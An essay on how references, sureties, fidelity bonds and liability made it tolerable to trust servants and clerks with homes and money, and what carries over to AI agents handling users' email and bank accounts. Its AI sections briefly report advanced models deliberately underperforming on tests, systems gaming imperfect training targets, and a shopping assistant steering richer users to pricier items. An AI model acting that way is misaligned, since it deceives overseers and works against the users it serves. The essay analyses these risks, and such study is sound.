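# Vetting, bonding and liability for people trusted with homes and money, and what carries over to AI agents

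## Why handing over keys is a problem of trust

Vetting, bonding and liability are ways to make it tolerable to give a stranger access to a home or to money. Vetting means checking the stranger first. A bond is a third party's promise to pay if the stranger steals, and liability is a legal duty to pay for harm afterward. All three were developed for human workers. People have now started to give similar access to software, which raises the question of whether these arrangements would work there too.

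A householder who is out all day gives a cleaner a door key and the alarm code for a three-hour visit every Tuesday. The job is to clean the floors, the kitchen and the bathroom, but the key opens the door at any hour of any day, and once inside the cleaner can also reach the bedroom drawers, the post on the hall table and perhaps an unlocked laptop. Age UK, a British charity for older people, advises anyone hiring a cleaner to check that they are qualified, insured and registered with an appropriate organisation.

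Someone might connect an AI program to their email and ask it to pay the household bills. The program would search the inbox for the electricity bill, read the amount and due date, log in to the bank and send the payment. *Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes people whose software already reads every message, decides which to ignore, drafts some replies for approval and sends others by itself. *AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks* (Barrett and Olinger, 2026) reports that software is also gaining the power to move money. According to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, many bank customers hand over their username and password.

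The **principal** is the person who delegates, meaning the householder in the first case and the user in the second. A **trusted person** is a human who has access to someone else's home, keys, money or accounts. An **AI agent** is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with a user's accounts or devices. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes it as a language model plus the means to plan, store information and use outside tools, which can include the user's login details. The **provider** is the company that builds or runs an AI agent and offers it to users.

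Economists and lawyers use "agent" for anyone who acts on a principal's behalf, human or not. That can be confusing, so "delegate" is a better word for both the cleaner and the software. The legal sense is also fairly narrow. Kolt quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American common law, under which both sides must consent to the relationship and the agent must act subject to the principal's control. The Restatement says this control will be incomplete, because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands."

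### What the two cases share

In both cases the delegate gets more access than any one task needs. The cleaner needs to get into three rooms on Tuesdays, but a house key can't be limited to those rooms and that day. The legal scholar Tamar Frankel, whom Kolt cites, made the general point that delegates are able to use a power for more purposes than they are allowed to.

Software permissions are often broad, although programmers can limit access more finely than a brass key can. Google's list of the permissions that an outside program can request for a Gmail account describes the one for reading mail as "View your email messages and settings." A bill-paying agent with that permission can read a letter from the hospital as well as the electricity bill. Google has a separate permission for sending mail. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, argues that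 assistants should respect this separation, so that permission to read an inbox does not automatically become permission to send from it.

Careless design explains only part of the excess. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, point out that a general-purpose agent does many different jobs, so a single set of permissions wide enough for all of them will often be too wide for each. In their example, someone asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues in one software project. The assistant needs two read-only tools for that project. A common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every project the user can reach. The user could issue a narrower token, but it would be useless for the next job, which might be to repair some code.

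The software could start with narrow access and ask whenever it needs more, but this moves the work back to the user. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, and they take this as a sign that people tend to approve requests without much scrutiny so they can get on with the job. That may well be right, but the percentage alone can't establish it, because most of those requests may have deserved approval.

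A second similarity is that the principal cannot watch everything. A householder who follows the cleaner from room to room saves some effort but no time, and the same is true of a user who reads every message before the AI agent does. Kolt treats this as a structural feature of delegation, because tighter control protects the principal but past some point defeats the purpose of delegating.

A person's attention is also limited. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows the idea of "span of control", the number of workers one manager can effectively manage, from the study of organisations. It says we need to work out how many AI agents one person can oversee without tiring or missing too many errors. It also notes that some work is much easier to check than other work. A user can confirm in a minute that the electricity company received £84, but would have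 to read the emails an agent ignored to confirm that they were all unimportant. Providers still rely on users to supervise. Google's help page *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* warns that the software can make mistakes and do unexpected things, and calls the user's supervision important for preventing harm.

Finally, some losses are irreversible. Tomašev and colleagues sort tasks by how reversible their effects are. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending it to an outsider, deleting a database or executing a financial trade is not. Vogel similarly notes that a shop may refund a mistaken purchase, but an intimate disclosure cannot be taken back. Cleaners can cause both kinds of loss. Money will replace a broken lamp, but it will do very little for someone whose cleaner has read their diary and told the neighbours. A mechanism that only pays out afterwards therefore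 works well for replaceable property but poorly for breaches of privacy.

### Hidden qualities and hidden conduct

Economists call the difficulty of delegation the principal–agent problem, and they attribute it to the delegate knowing things that the principal does not. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) divides the problem into hidden information and hidden action. These are more commonly called **adverse selection** and **moral hazard**, terms from the insurance trade that Arrow thought fit only special cases.

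Adverse selection concerns what the principal cannot see before choosing. In Arrow's example of life insurance, some customers know they are likely to die young, but the insurer can't tell which ones. If everyone pays the same premium, those customers buy more cover and the healthy buy less, so the insurer ends up with a riskier group than it priced for.

The same thing can happen with cleaners. Suppose half the cleaners in a town are careful and worth £20 an hour to a household, while the other half are careless and worth £10. A householder who can't tell them apart will offer at most £15. A careful cleaner who can earn £17 in an office takes the office job. Only the careless cleaners are left, and when householders find this out, the going rate drops to £10. Many households that would have paid £20 for a careful cleaner now can't find one. Anything that lets careful cleaners prove they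 are careful would help both sides, which is the economic case for vetting.

With an AI agent, the hidden quality might be its competence or how reliably it follows instructions. Kolt notes that users are likely to know little about an agent's abilities before they deploy it, especially in a setting where it is new. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) also predicts that adverse selection will matter a great deal when an agent has just come out and the public has little experience of it. A cleaner knows whether they have stolen before, but with an AI agent the better-informed party is usually the provider, which has seen the test results and the complaints. Even the provider may not know what the agent will do with a task that nobody has tried.

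Moral hazard concerns what the principal cannot see after handing over access. In insurance, where the idea originated, Arrow says that fire cover weakens the incentive to be careful and even creates an incentive for arson. He adds that hidden conduct is a problem only if the result also depends on something else, because otherwise the principal could infer the conduct from the result. If a householder notices that a ring is missing, the cleaner may have taken it, or the householder may have left it at the gym. If rings never went missing for innocent reasons, the householder would know from the loss that the cleaner had taken it, and would not need to watch the cleaner.

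*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) describes a simple commercial version of this problem for AI agents. The user states a goal and receives a finished product without seeing how much work went into it or which choices the software made. If the bill depends on the amount of computation, the user cannot easily tell whether the job needed that much.

Software has no financial needs of its own, so "hazard" of this kind may not apply to it. Tomašev and colleagues grant that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda against their users, although they point to controlled experiments in which advanced models deliberately underperformed on tests. Their main worry is that developers may train a system towards an imperfect stand-in for what they want, and the system then does well on the stand-in at the expense of the real goal. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) uses the term "adversarial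 delegation" for the case where the average price of what a shopping assistant recommends is higher for a rich user than for a poor one, though the user never asked for that. This definition uses only inputs and outputs, so it applies whether or not the software intends to overcharge the user.

Adverse selection and moral hazard need different remedies. Good vetting deals with adverse selection but can leave moral hazard untouched, because a cleaner with no history of theft may later fall into debt and be tempted to steal. Close supervision helps with moral hazard, but it doesn't prevent a bad cleaner from being hired and may catch them only after they have been let into the house.

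### Before, during and after

Some mechanisms act before the delegate gets access. References pass on what earlier employers saw, tests measure ability, and licences show that an official body has run checks. Limits on scope (the actions the access permits), records of what the delegate did, and supervision act while the access lasts. Bonds, insurance and liability have their most visible effect after a loss, though someone has to arrange the first two in advance.

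Besides acting at different times, these mechanisms serve three different purposes. **Selecting** keeps bad delegates from getting access. **Deterring** gives a delegate, or whoever backs the delegate, a reason to behave well. **Compensating** covers the principal's loss. Many mechanisms do more than one of these, but hardly any does all three well.

| Mechanism | Selecting | Deterring | Compensating |
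|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Passes on earlier employers' experience | A worker who will need the next reference has reason to behave | No |
| Test | Shows whether the delegate can do the job | Little | No |
| Licence | Keeps out those who fail the checks | The licensing body can withdraw it | Rarely |
| Limit on scope | No | No, but it shrinks the possible loss | No |
| Record of actions | Helps the next principal choose | Raises the chance of getting caught | Supplies proof for a claim |
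| Supervision | Little | Raises the chance of getting caught | No |
| Bond | The company behind it can refuse a bad risk | That company can pursue the thief for what it paid | Yes, up to a limit |
| Insurance | The insurer can refuse or charge more | Weak, and sometimes negative | Yes, up to a limit |
| Liability | Whoever must pay has reason to choose carefully | The threat of having to pay | Yes, if the defendant has money |

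A limit on scope reduces the harm that the other mechanisms have to deal with, though it does none of the three jobs directly. Unlike the other mechanisms, it works just as well on a delegate who is dishonest, incompetent or merely confused.

The jobs can also conflict. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) defines moral hazard as a delegate taking more risk than the principal would like because the delegate does not bear the full consequences. Insurance that pays the victim at no cost to the wrongdoer therefore compensates well but deters badly. The main appeal of liability is that it makes the wrongdoer pay, but the same paper warns that legal enforcement is slow and uncertain. If a cleaner has no savings, a lawsuit would do little to deter them or compensate the householder.

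Economists expect some loss to remain even after the principal has paid for every worthwhile safeguard. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes the same point about AI, that monitoring and bonding reduce the loss from delegation but don't eliminate it. Safeguards should therefore be judged by comparing their expense and inconvenience with the loss they prevent or repay, rather than by whether they eliminate all loss.

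With software, each of the three jobs also raises the question of whom it should affect. A cleaner can lose a reputation, a job or their liberty, but an AI agent has no savings to forfeit, so the threat of having to pay must be directed at the provider or the user. Kolt doubts that the usual combination of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will be effective for AI agents that make decisions people cannot interpret and that act far faster and on a far larger scale than any human worker.

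## Servants' references, from 1700 to modern field experiments

The easiest way to judge a stranger is to ask someone who has already employed them. In eighteenth-century England, a statement from a servant's current or former employer about the servant's honesty, ability and conduct was called a **character**. Householders had good reason to want one, because a maid or footman often lived in their home and soon learned where they kept the silver.

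### How a character worked

The master or mistress usually gave the character, in writing or in person, though a relative, housekeeper or steward could do it for them. According to Jane Austen's World, a history website, written characters mattered most when the new employer was a stranger. A careful mistress would call at the servant's previous house to ask questions, which was safer than relying on a letter because she could at least see that the house existed and that the person answering lived there.

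No law obliged an employer to give a character, and according to the same website a servant without one found it almost impossible to get a good place. A maid could lose her livelihood because her mistress was vindictive, had died, or didn't bother to write. This gave employers a lot of power, though perhaps less than these cases suggest. Philobiblon's *The problem of servants*, a blog post on a chapter by the historian Patty Seleski, describes London maids who readily left their jobs, confident of finding another. Both accounts can be true if the best households insisted on characters while others, short of help, hired servants without them. In that case a servant dismissed for theft could still find work and steal again, though probably in a poorer household.

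Theft by servants was a common complaint. In *Everybody's Business is Nobody's Business* (1725), Daniel Defoe complained that the published reports of London trials were full of maids who had robbed their employers, and he blamed this on pride. Anxious householders read these reports, though trial reports can't show what share of maids stole anything.

In 1749 the novelist and magistrate Henry Fielding and his half-brother John launched a business that matched servants with employers. Fielding's *A plan of the Universal Register-Office* (1753) advertises two offices, one in the Strand and one in Bishopsgate Street. Registry offices like these kept lists of servants looking for work, so employers could find one without going through friends and neighbours. They also dealt in loans and property.

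A register gave both sides more choice, but it also made it more likely that the old and new employers had never met. The new employer then had to trust a written reference or the care of the office. The proprietors made their living by bringing people together, so they had little incentive to turn anyone away. In *An appeal to the public; against the growing evil of universal register-offices* (1757), Philanthropos promised to expose the proprietors' "various Frauds and Impositions", although a hostile pamphlet is weak evidence of how common those frauds were.

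### Forged characters and the Act of 1792

A servant's character, or reference, was easy to fake. A servant with a bad record could write one, change a date on a genuine one to cover a gap, or get a friend to pose as the former mistress when the new employer called. In *The laws of masters and servants considered* (1790), Huntingford, writing as secretary of a society for encouraging good servants, commented on a bill to prevent the forging of characters.

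Several householders in London and Westminster who had hired servants on false references petitioned Parliament. The best known was Richard Brocklesby, a doctor and friend of Samuel Johnson. Thieves robbed his London house, and he was convinced that they had used information from a servant whom he would never have hired without such glowing references (Verkaik 2008, *Time for the abolition of the workhouse and the bawdy house?*). A House of Commons committee examined the petition, and its report led to the *Servants’ Characters Act 1792*.

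The Act created five groups of offences:

| Section | Who could commit it | Forbidden conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone posing as an employer, or as an employer's relative, housekeeper, steward, agent or servant | Giving a servant a false character |
| 2 | Anyone | Knowingly misstating in writing how long a servant had worked, or in what post |
| 3 | Anyone | Knowingly misstating in writing when a servant left, or denying in writing that they had been in service before |
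| 4 | A servant | Claiming a job they never had, using a false certificate or altering a genuine one |
| 5 | A servant | Pretending never to have been in service |

A maid dismissed for stealing had a reason to commit the last offence. Although experience ought to help a servant find work, she would do better posing as a beginner than naming her last mistress, who could describe the theft.

Most of these offences concern facts that someone could check, such as dates, posts and the identity of the writer. The Act did much less about dishonest opinions. Section 1 applied only to someone who both posed as somebody else and gave a false character, so it seems not to have covered a real mistress who knowingly called a thief honest. She would also have escaped sections 2 and 3 if she got the dates right.

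Two local magistrates could convict on a confession or the oath of a single witness. The penalty was £20, probably more than most maids earned in a year, and the magistrates could imprison anyone who did not pay. The Act also offered immunity to a servant who informed on an accomplice before being reported, provided the accomplice was then convicted. This was sensible because a fake mistress and the servant she vouched for were often the only two people who knew about the fraud, and the offer gave her a reason to fear the servant.

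It is hard to tell whether any of this worked. Verkaik reports that the Law Commission, which reviews English law, found only one reported case under the Act in more than two hundred years, *R v Costello and Bishop* (1910), which concerned an employer's liability for a false reference. There may have been more prosecutions, because law reports mainly cover disputes about what the law means, and the Act sent offenders to local magistrates, whose routine convictions seldom appear in those reports. Victorian newspaper police reports did describe people who posed as employers or supplied forged references.

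The Act did not end the practice. A household dictionary of 1858–59, whose advice is reprinted in HRM Guide's *The Victorian Character Reference*, urged employers to take great care to avoid "being cheated with testimonials that are utterly false" and said such cheating was not at all uncommon.

This rarely enforced law may have lasted so long because the threat was useful by itself. In 1792 the Society for the Increase and Encouragement of Good Servants printed a summary of the Act alongside its own rules, and that summary might have deterred servants who read it. The small number of prosecutions could mean either that the Act deterred people or that nobody bothered to use it.

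I think the Act more likely survived in its later years because keeping it caused no trouble. Parliament trimmed its wording repeatedly between 1871 and 1981, each time because a broader reform of courts, bail or forgery had made a phrase redundant. It repealed the Act for Scotland in the *Statute Law (Repeals) Act 1993* and for everywhere else on 21 July 2008. By then general fraud law covered false references, and people harmed by them could sue for damages.

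### Why employers say less than they know

Forged references came from people who had no right to write them. Genuine employers knew the most about a servant, but they had reason to keep quiet because either the servant or the new employer could sue them.

A master who knowingly gave a servant a false "character", or reference, was liable to the new master for the harm that followed. In one case the servant robbed the new household and was hanged for it, and the court held the person who wrote the reference liable for damages.

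The servant could also sue if a false character cost them a job. The writer had a defence called qualified privilege, which protected a bad character given honestly and without malice. This defence was strong enough to defeat a claim by a cook named Gardiner. Her former mistress told her new mistress in conversation that Gardiner was very dishonest, and later admitted in a letter that she had no actual knowledge of any dishonesty. The court still treated the conversation as privileged.

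An honest writer who was sued would therefore probably win, but would still have to defend the case. Being frank also benefited only the next household, not the writer. Employers could legally avoid the risk of a suit by saying nothing. Holland, in *The Engagement of Servants*, quotes an 1883 household manual which told employers that they did not have to give a character unless they had agreed to when they hired the servant.

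An employer's refusal to write a character can also be informative, but only if employers refuse selectively. Suppose 100 servants are looking for work, and 10 of them have stolen from an employer. If employers write characters for all the honest servants and none of the thieves, every servant without a character is a thief. If half of the employers, chosen at random, stop writing characters for anybody, the group without characters contains 45 honest servants and all 10 thieves, so only 18% of that group are thieves. If every employer refuses, the next household can learn nothing from a missing character, and the 90 honest servants lose the chance to prove themselves.

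In *Spring (A.P.) v Guardian Assurance Plc and Others* (1994), English judges gave employers another reason to refuse to give references. Mr Spring sold insurance for a firm in Cirencester until its new chief executive, who did not get on with him, dismissed him in 1989. He applied to represent another insurer, which industry rules required to ask for references. Guardian Assurance described him in its reply as a man of "little or no integrity" and accused him of a serious case of mis-selling. That insurer and two others that received the same reference turned him down.

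The trial judge found no malice. The woman who compiled the reference had accurately passed on what colleagues told her, and they believed it. But they had made their accusations without investigating properly, and an investigation would have shown that Spring had been incompetent rather than dishonest. Honest belief would have protected the company under the old approach, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that it was not enough. XpertHR's *Negligence* summarises the ruling as requiring an employer to take reasonable care in compiling a reference and in obtaining the information behind it, and to pay for the subject's financial loss if it fails.

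Lord Keith alone dissented, on grounds of public policy. According to *U.K. decision rules employers liable for negligent references*, the majority accepted that the ruling might make some employers less frank, but gave more weight to a person's ability to earn a living. Lord Lowry dismissed the danger as "a spectre conjured up by the defendants to frighten your Lordships into submission", as quoted in the Court of Appeal's *Cox v Sun Alliance Life Ltd* (2001).

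*Cox* shows why employers still became wary of giving references. Michael Cox, a branch manager, left an insurer after a dispute. His settlement included a favourable but rather bland reference. One of the insurer's personnel managers then spoke to Cox's new employer by telephone, and Cox had to leave that job too. The insurer had heard an allegation that Cox's wife received £1,000 for his help with a business purchase. The trial judge called the allegation baseless and held the insurer negligent. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Mummery said that a reference should mention only matters that the employer has properly investigated and has reasonable grounds to believe. Personnel Today's *References* (2001) concluded that giving no reference, or only a standard one, now looked more attractive.

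Truth is not a complete defence either. Law Gazette's *Employment law* describes a case in which an employer's reference revealed complaints that the employee had never heard about. An appeal tribunal agreed that this was unfair, even though the reference was accurate. Employers can mention untested concerns in some circumstances. The employer in Employment Cases Update's *Jackson v Liverpool* did so and won, but only on appeal.

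The evidence that references became less informative is mostly impressions from people in the trade. Commercial Motor, a magazine for hauliers, predicted in December 1994 that firms would find it harder to learn about recruits. *Reference problems?*, by the law firm Wards, reports that larger employers are more likely to give only basic information, such as dates and the last job title. I would want a count of references before and after 1994 to be confident that *Spring* caused this, but it did give employers a reason to say less. Wards also notes that healthcare, teaching and financial services may require fuller references, which is one way to keep references informative. Criminal record checks are another way to learn about a recruit, and they don't rely on a former employer's candour.

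### Referrals that put the referrer's wages at risk

A referrer who stands to lose money has a reason to recommend carefully and to make sure the recruit behaves. Private guarantors took on this risk by promising to cover a loss. Heath (2012), in *Why do Firms Hire using Referrals?*, found a less formal version in Bangladeshi garment factories, where a worker who brings in a relative may miss a pay rise if the relative does badly.

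Heath's explanation starts from moral hazard. A factory cannot easily see how hard someone works, because a quality checker has to examine each garment by hand. It could reward good results with a higher wage later. Suppose that working hard costs the worker *c* in effort and raises the chance of a good result from *q* to *p*, and that the worker values a unit of later pay at δ today. Hard work is worthwhile only if the extra pay for a good result is at least

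*c* / [δ(*p* − *q*)].

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a worker needs 100 taka to make up for the effort, that the effort raises the chance of success from 40% to 80%, and that the worker values later pay as much as pay now. The reward for success then has to be at least 100 / 0.4 = 250 taka. The factory can't create this gap by cutting the pay of those who fail, because they would leave for another factory. It could fund the later rewards by paying everyone less at the start, but only down to the minimum wage, which was about $22 a month at the time.

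A referral avoids this problem. If the relative who made the referral loses 150 taka when the recruit does badly, and the family can make the recruit repay it, the recruit has 150 taka at stake before the factory offers anything. A raise of 100 taka makes up the rest. The factory can then afford to hire someone it would otherwise have turned away.

Heath tested this with a 2009 survey of garment workers that recorded each worker's monthly wages in every factory where they had worked. About 32% had got their current job through a referral, and 65% of those referrals came from relatives. Many of these relatives lived in the same extended-family compound as the recruit, so Heath could match the referrer's wage history with the recruit's.

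Two relatives' wages might rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the referral, such as similar talents or a good year at the factory. Heath therefore compared the same pair's wages in the factory where the referral took place and when they worked elsewhere, while allowing for shocks that would affect family members in the same factory anyway. Their wages moved together more closely in the referral factory, which fits the idea that the factory holds the referrer partly responsible. As the model predicts, recruits also tended to have fewer visible skills than other workers, while referrers had more. The final version, Heath (2018), keeps the main conclusion and rejects the alternative that referrals only help factories pick workers with hidden talent.

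I find this fairly convincing for these factories, although it is an inference from wage records. Heath knew of no written contract that tied a referrer's pay to a recruit's performance, but workers described an unwritten one. They said they wanted to do well because otherwise the person who referred them would look bad and might miss a promotion. When Heath asked current workers whether they knew anyone they would not refer because the person would be a bad worker, 85% said no. She reads this as a sign that referrals do not work by screening people out, but respondents may have been reluctant to speak ill of their friends.

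The result may depend on close family ties. Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, ran three field experiments in an online labour market. Referred workers performed better than their visible qualifications suggested, especially when they worked directly with the referrer. But Pallais and Sands found no evidence that referred workers tried harder for the referrer's sake. Someone who shares a compound with their referrer has to face them every evening, but most people who find work through a website don't.

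### Reference letters in South Africa

Abel, Burger and Piraino (2020), in *The Value of Reference Letters*, tested a reference closer to the old written character. They gave a one-page form to young unemployed South Africans who had some work experience but no university degree. The form was for a former employer to fill in, with ratings of skills such as numeracy and qualities such as reliability.

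In the first experiment, researchers encouraged 441 people to get a reference letter, and 31% returned one. The researchers then sent out 2,050 job applications for those who did, attaching the letter to only some of each person's applications. A difference in responses therefore can't come from better workers being more likely to have letters. Employers responded to 4.2% of applications without a letter and 6.7% of those with one. Interview requests rose from 2.4% to 3.9%. The whole effect came from women, whose response rate roughly doubled, while men's barely changed.

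Letters could attract more responses without being accurate, so Abel and colleagues gave the jobseekers a literacy and numeracy test and kept the scores from employers. With letters, employers were 6.3 percentage points more likely to respond to someone near the top of the ability range than to someone near the bottom, compared with 1.8 points without letters. The letters helped employers find abler candidates, and former employers' ratings also matched the test scores reasonably well.

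About 11% of the letters gave the top rating in every category. Employers seem to have disbelieved them, since the chance of an interview dropped sharply for candidates with perfect ratings. Yet these candidates did best on the test. A generous former employer could therefore harm a good worker by leaving out all criticism.

The second experiment followed 1,267 people, half of whom the researchers encouraged to get a letter. After three months, 11.7% of the women in the other half had work, and the rate was 5.9 percentage points higher among the women who were encouraged. Men saw no benefit, and the effect for both sexes together was too small to distinguish from chance. These results are short-term, but they agree with the pattern in the first experiment.

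Although letters are useful, only about 4% of jobseekers with work experience had one. Some 86% of those without a letter had never asked for one. Employers' fear of writing letters, the reason the English cases would suggest, did not explain the shortage in South Africa. Among people who tried to get a letter after the researchers encouraged them, only 4% failed because the employer refused. In a third experiment, with 498 people, a text message about the benefits of letters raised the share who obtained one by about 13 percentage points, while an offer of phone credit worth half a day's pay had no clear effect.

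People may also have had a low opinion of reference letters because those already in circulation often lacked basic information. Of the 30 that Abel and colleagues collected, only 48% were signed and 56% had contact details, so an employer often could not call the writer. Just 18% gave the reason the worker had left.

### What makes a reference informative

For a reference to be reliable, its writer has to have seen the person's work. This explains why employers' ratings in South Africa tracked ability, and why the Act of 1792 targeted servants who invented past jobs and people who posed as employers. It also limits what a reference can cover, because a former employer sees every day whether someone can count but may never see whether they steal. Abel and colleagues tested literacy and numeracy, not honesty. A householder should probably trust a reference more on a cleaner's work than on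 the cleaner's honesty.

The reader of a reference also needs to know who wrote it. A name and address let a new employer ask follow-up questions, as an eighteenth-century mistress did when she called at the servant's previous house, and make it possible to sue over a lie. Abel and colleagues did not verify that the letters in their study were genuine, but the letters were still useful on average. That is reassuring about ordinary jobseekers, but it is weak evidence about the few who would forge a letter to get inside a house.

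Finally, the writer of a reference should have something to lose from being wrong. The South African employers had no obvious stake and still gave useful ratings, so a stake matters less when the writer has no motive to mislead. It matters much more when a mistress wants to get rid of a thief, or when the writer profits from a good report, as an AI company may when it reports on its own model. The type of stake matters too. *Spring* gives an employer something to lose from careless criticism, but an employer who stays silent about a thief risks nothing. In Heath's factories, the referrer loses out when the recruit turns out badly, which is the outcome the new employer cares about.

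## From friends as guarantors to companies selling fidelity bonds

Employers in Georgian London who put someone in charge of money asked for friends or relatives who would act as **sureties**, promising to repay anything that person stole. A bank clerk's surety had far more at stake than a garment worker who refers a relative. In 1840 a London company began to sell the same promise for a fee, under a contract that insurers now call a **fidelity bond**.

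### Friends and relatives as guarantors

The earliest sureties were hostages. According to *The Surety*, a history in an American law review, a debtor who could not pay at once might hand over a relative or friend. The creditor could keep this person in irons and take revenge on them if the money never came, so the hostage had a strong reason to make the debtor pay. As courts became better at enforcing debts, creditors began to accept a promise of money instead of a hostage.

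The Bank of England relied on such promises when it had to hire quickly during the wars with France. Its staff grew from about 300 clerks in the mid-1780s to over 900 in 1815, according to Murphy (2015), *Writes a fair hand and appears to be well qualified*. Every clerk had to provide personal security, and the amount rose with his responsibilities. The Bank kept its records of guarantors up to date and pursued compensation after large losses, whether the clerk had stolen or only made a mistake. It also required a director's recommendation, except from the sons of long-serving staff, and asked applicants about their debts. Murphy suggests these personal connections screened out some bad applicants and may have reduced dishonesty later.

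A guarantor who had known a clerk since childhood could judge his honesty better than the Bank could, and had a strong reason to refuse if in doubt. Once the clerk was hired, the guarantor might notice things that an employer would miss, such as gambling or sudden wealth. The clerk knew that if he stole, his father or uncle would have to pay. So a single promise helped select honest clerks, gave them a reason to stay honest, and compensated the employer if they didn't.

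But affection can bias a guarantor's judgement. In *Annals, Anecdotes and Legends*, an 1853 history of life insurance, Francis pointed out that relatives would often guarantee someone whom a company would refuse. If they were wrong, they could lose their savings. Most earned nothing for taking this risk, and they had no income from other guarantees to offset the loss.

The employer could not count on the money either. A father might not have it, or the employer might feel too sorry for him to ask. Francis describes how hard it was to demand payment from a "broken-hearted parent", and reports that bankers and merchants often gave up their claim instead. Judges could be sympathetic too. *The Surety* quotes a court that was "very glad" to find grounds for helping a surety, and suggests that people naturally feel for someone who took on another person's debt without being paid to.

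The system was also unfair to honest people without rich friends. A guarantee showed that a clerk's family had money and would risk it, which had little to do with whether the clerk was honest. A bookkeeper whose father was a labourer might have an excellent record and still know nobody who could cover a £500 theft.

### A failed scheme and a successful company

In 1720, London promoters proposed to insure employers directly. This was the year of the South Sea Bubble, when investors bought shares in almost any new company. Francis lists 30 insurance projects from the time, including one at the Devil Tavern that would cover "all masters and mistresses" against theft by their servants. It hoped to raise £3 million by selling 3,000 shares at £1,000 each. Other projects offered insurance against highwaymen and lying. An official proclamation soon ended the bubble companies.

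Penniman's *Manual of Fidelity Insurance and Corporate Suretyship* (1911) describes a London society of 1720 for guaranteeing servants as the first recorded attempt at anything like fidelity insurance. Even if run honestly, such a scheme would have been difficult to operate, because the promoters probably had no figures on how often servants stole, and the keenest customers would have been householders who already suspected their own servants.

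The National Archives' *Records relating to the Guarantee Society* credits the idea for the Society to Henry Rodgers, a Bank of England official who wanted to help people who had stood surety for friends or relatives and been let down by them. He and fellow founder George Palmer collected figures from the Bank, other bankers and brewers, then called a meeting of interested parties on 27 September 1839. The Society opened on 24 June 1840 and guaranteed postmasters, bank staff, insurance agents and, in time, telegraph workers.

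The Society could use the data to set a price. Suppose one clerk in 500 steals each year and the average theft is £200. The expected loss is £200 / 500, or 40p per clerk per year. A company that guarantees thousands of clerks at £1 each can pay for the thefts and its own expenses. A father who guarantees one clerk will most likely pay nothing, but he has a small chance of losing £200.

Critics objected that company bonds lacked "moral security", because a clerk who would never ruin his father might not mind costing a company money. Francis reports that this fear did not come true, that clerks became independent instead of dishonest, and that companies paid claims much faster than relatives did. He was an enthusiast for insurance and gives no figures on theft, so his account is weak evidence that clerks behaved as well under company bonds as before. But employers evidently found the bonds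 useful. *Light Fingers and Visible Hands* (2021), a conference paper based on insurers' records, reports that British employers generally required workers to have such cover from the 1840s.

American companies started later. New York passed a law in 1853 that allowed companies to guarantee people in positions of trust, but Penniman reports that nobody formed a company under it until 1876, and that this company sold no fidelity insurance until 1880. Another law in 1881 let people use a company's guarantee in place of the personal security that various statutes required. By 1911 company bonds had almost entirely replaced private guarantors.

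Fidelity bonds also changed from contracts among three parties to insurance policies between two, the employer and the insurer, though people still use the old name for both, according to the Surety & Fidelity Association of America's *What is Fidelity*. Duke's *History and Development of Mercantile Crime Policies* traces today's American crime insurance to bonds that banks bought in the early 1900s. Insurers introduced the first separate policy for other businesses in 1940.

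### How a fidelity bond works

Suppose a shop hires a cashier and wants a $10,000 bond of the older kind. The cashier is the **bonded party**, whose honesty the bond guarantees. The shop is the **protected party**, which receives the money if the cashier steals, and the surety is the company that pays.

The cashier applies for the bond because the shop requires it. Penniman thought this made a surety's work harder than other insurers', since the surety might never discover many of the facts that affected the risk. For example, a cashier with gambling debts has a reason not to mention them.

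The surety charges a premium, which Lumen Learning, an open textbook, estimates at 1–4% of the bond amount for surety bonds in general and 5–20% for applicants the surety considers high-risk. A $10,000 bond would usually cost $100 to $400. *Fifty Years of Suretyship and Insurance* (Fitzpatrick and Buse, 1946), a history of one large American surety company, explains that underwriters compute rates from past losses, so rates go up when losses do.

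Before it agrees to a bond, the surety investigates the applicant. In Penniman's time it looked into the person's friends, debts, habits and way of life, and got a good report from former employers, covering at least ten years if possible. The head office did this in confidence and did not have to tell its local agent what it learned. This made the surety less likely to face a libel suit. It also made former employers more willing to answer, which overcame some of the reluctance that makes ordinary references so uninformative.

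It also had weaknesses. A surety would turn down applicants whose income was too low for the life their job required, so poorer people could still lose out. Applicants could hide their past. *Defalcations* (Lafrentz, 1924), a surety executive's article on embezzlement, describes a telegraph company that dismissed a young woman for taking about $450. She moved to another city, changed her name, got work at two more of the company's offices and stole over $3,000.

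Once the bond is in force, the employer has duties too. In *Guarantee Co. v. Mechanics Bank* (1902), a bank had agreed to notify the surety if it learned that its teller was speculating or gambling. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the bank had to pass on such a report even if the teller assured it that he had stopped. The notice gives the surety a chance to investigate or withdraw.

A company's threat to withdraw its guarantee can expose a theft. Lafrentz's company told an employee of one of the largest banks in the American Northwest that it intended to stop guaranteeing him. He resigned and went on a hunting trip, and while he was away the bank found that more than $150,000 was missing.

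The employer then had to prove both that the employee took the money and that he did so while the bond was in force. Lafrentz's company had guaranteed this man for only about two years. The bank's president was sure that all the thefts fell within that time, because he thought nobody could hide a shortage for long. The surety's examiners traced about $75,000 to earlier years but could not date the rest because many records were gone. The employee said he had taken $1,000 a month for more than twelve years. If that is true, he stole about $24,000 during the bond, but because of the missing records, the surety faced a claim for roughly three times as much.

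The surety pays only up to the limit of the bond. Lafrentz describes a Pennsylvania bank whose cashier helped a customer cheat it out of more than $97,000. The bank had bonded the cashier for $10,000, and the remaining loss ruined it.

After paying, the surety can try to recover the money from the thief. This right of **recourse** is very old. *The Surety* explains that Roman law came to treat a surety's payment as a purchase of the debt, which gave the surety the creditor's claim against the debtor. But the thief has often spent the money already. One man Lafrentz describes took more than $107,000 from four coal companies, and most of it was gone by the time anyone noticed.

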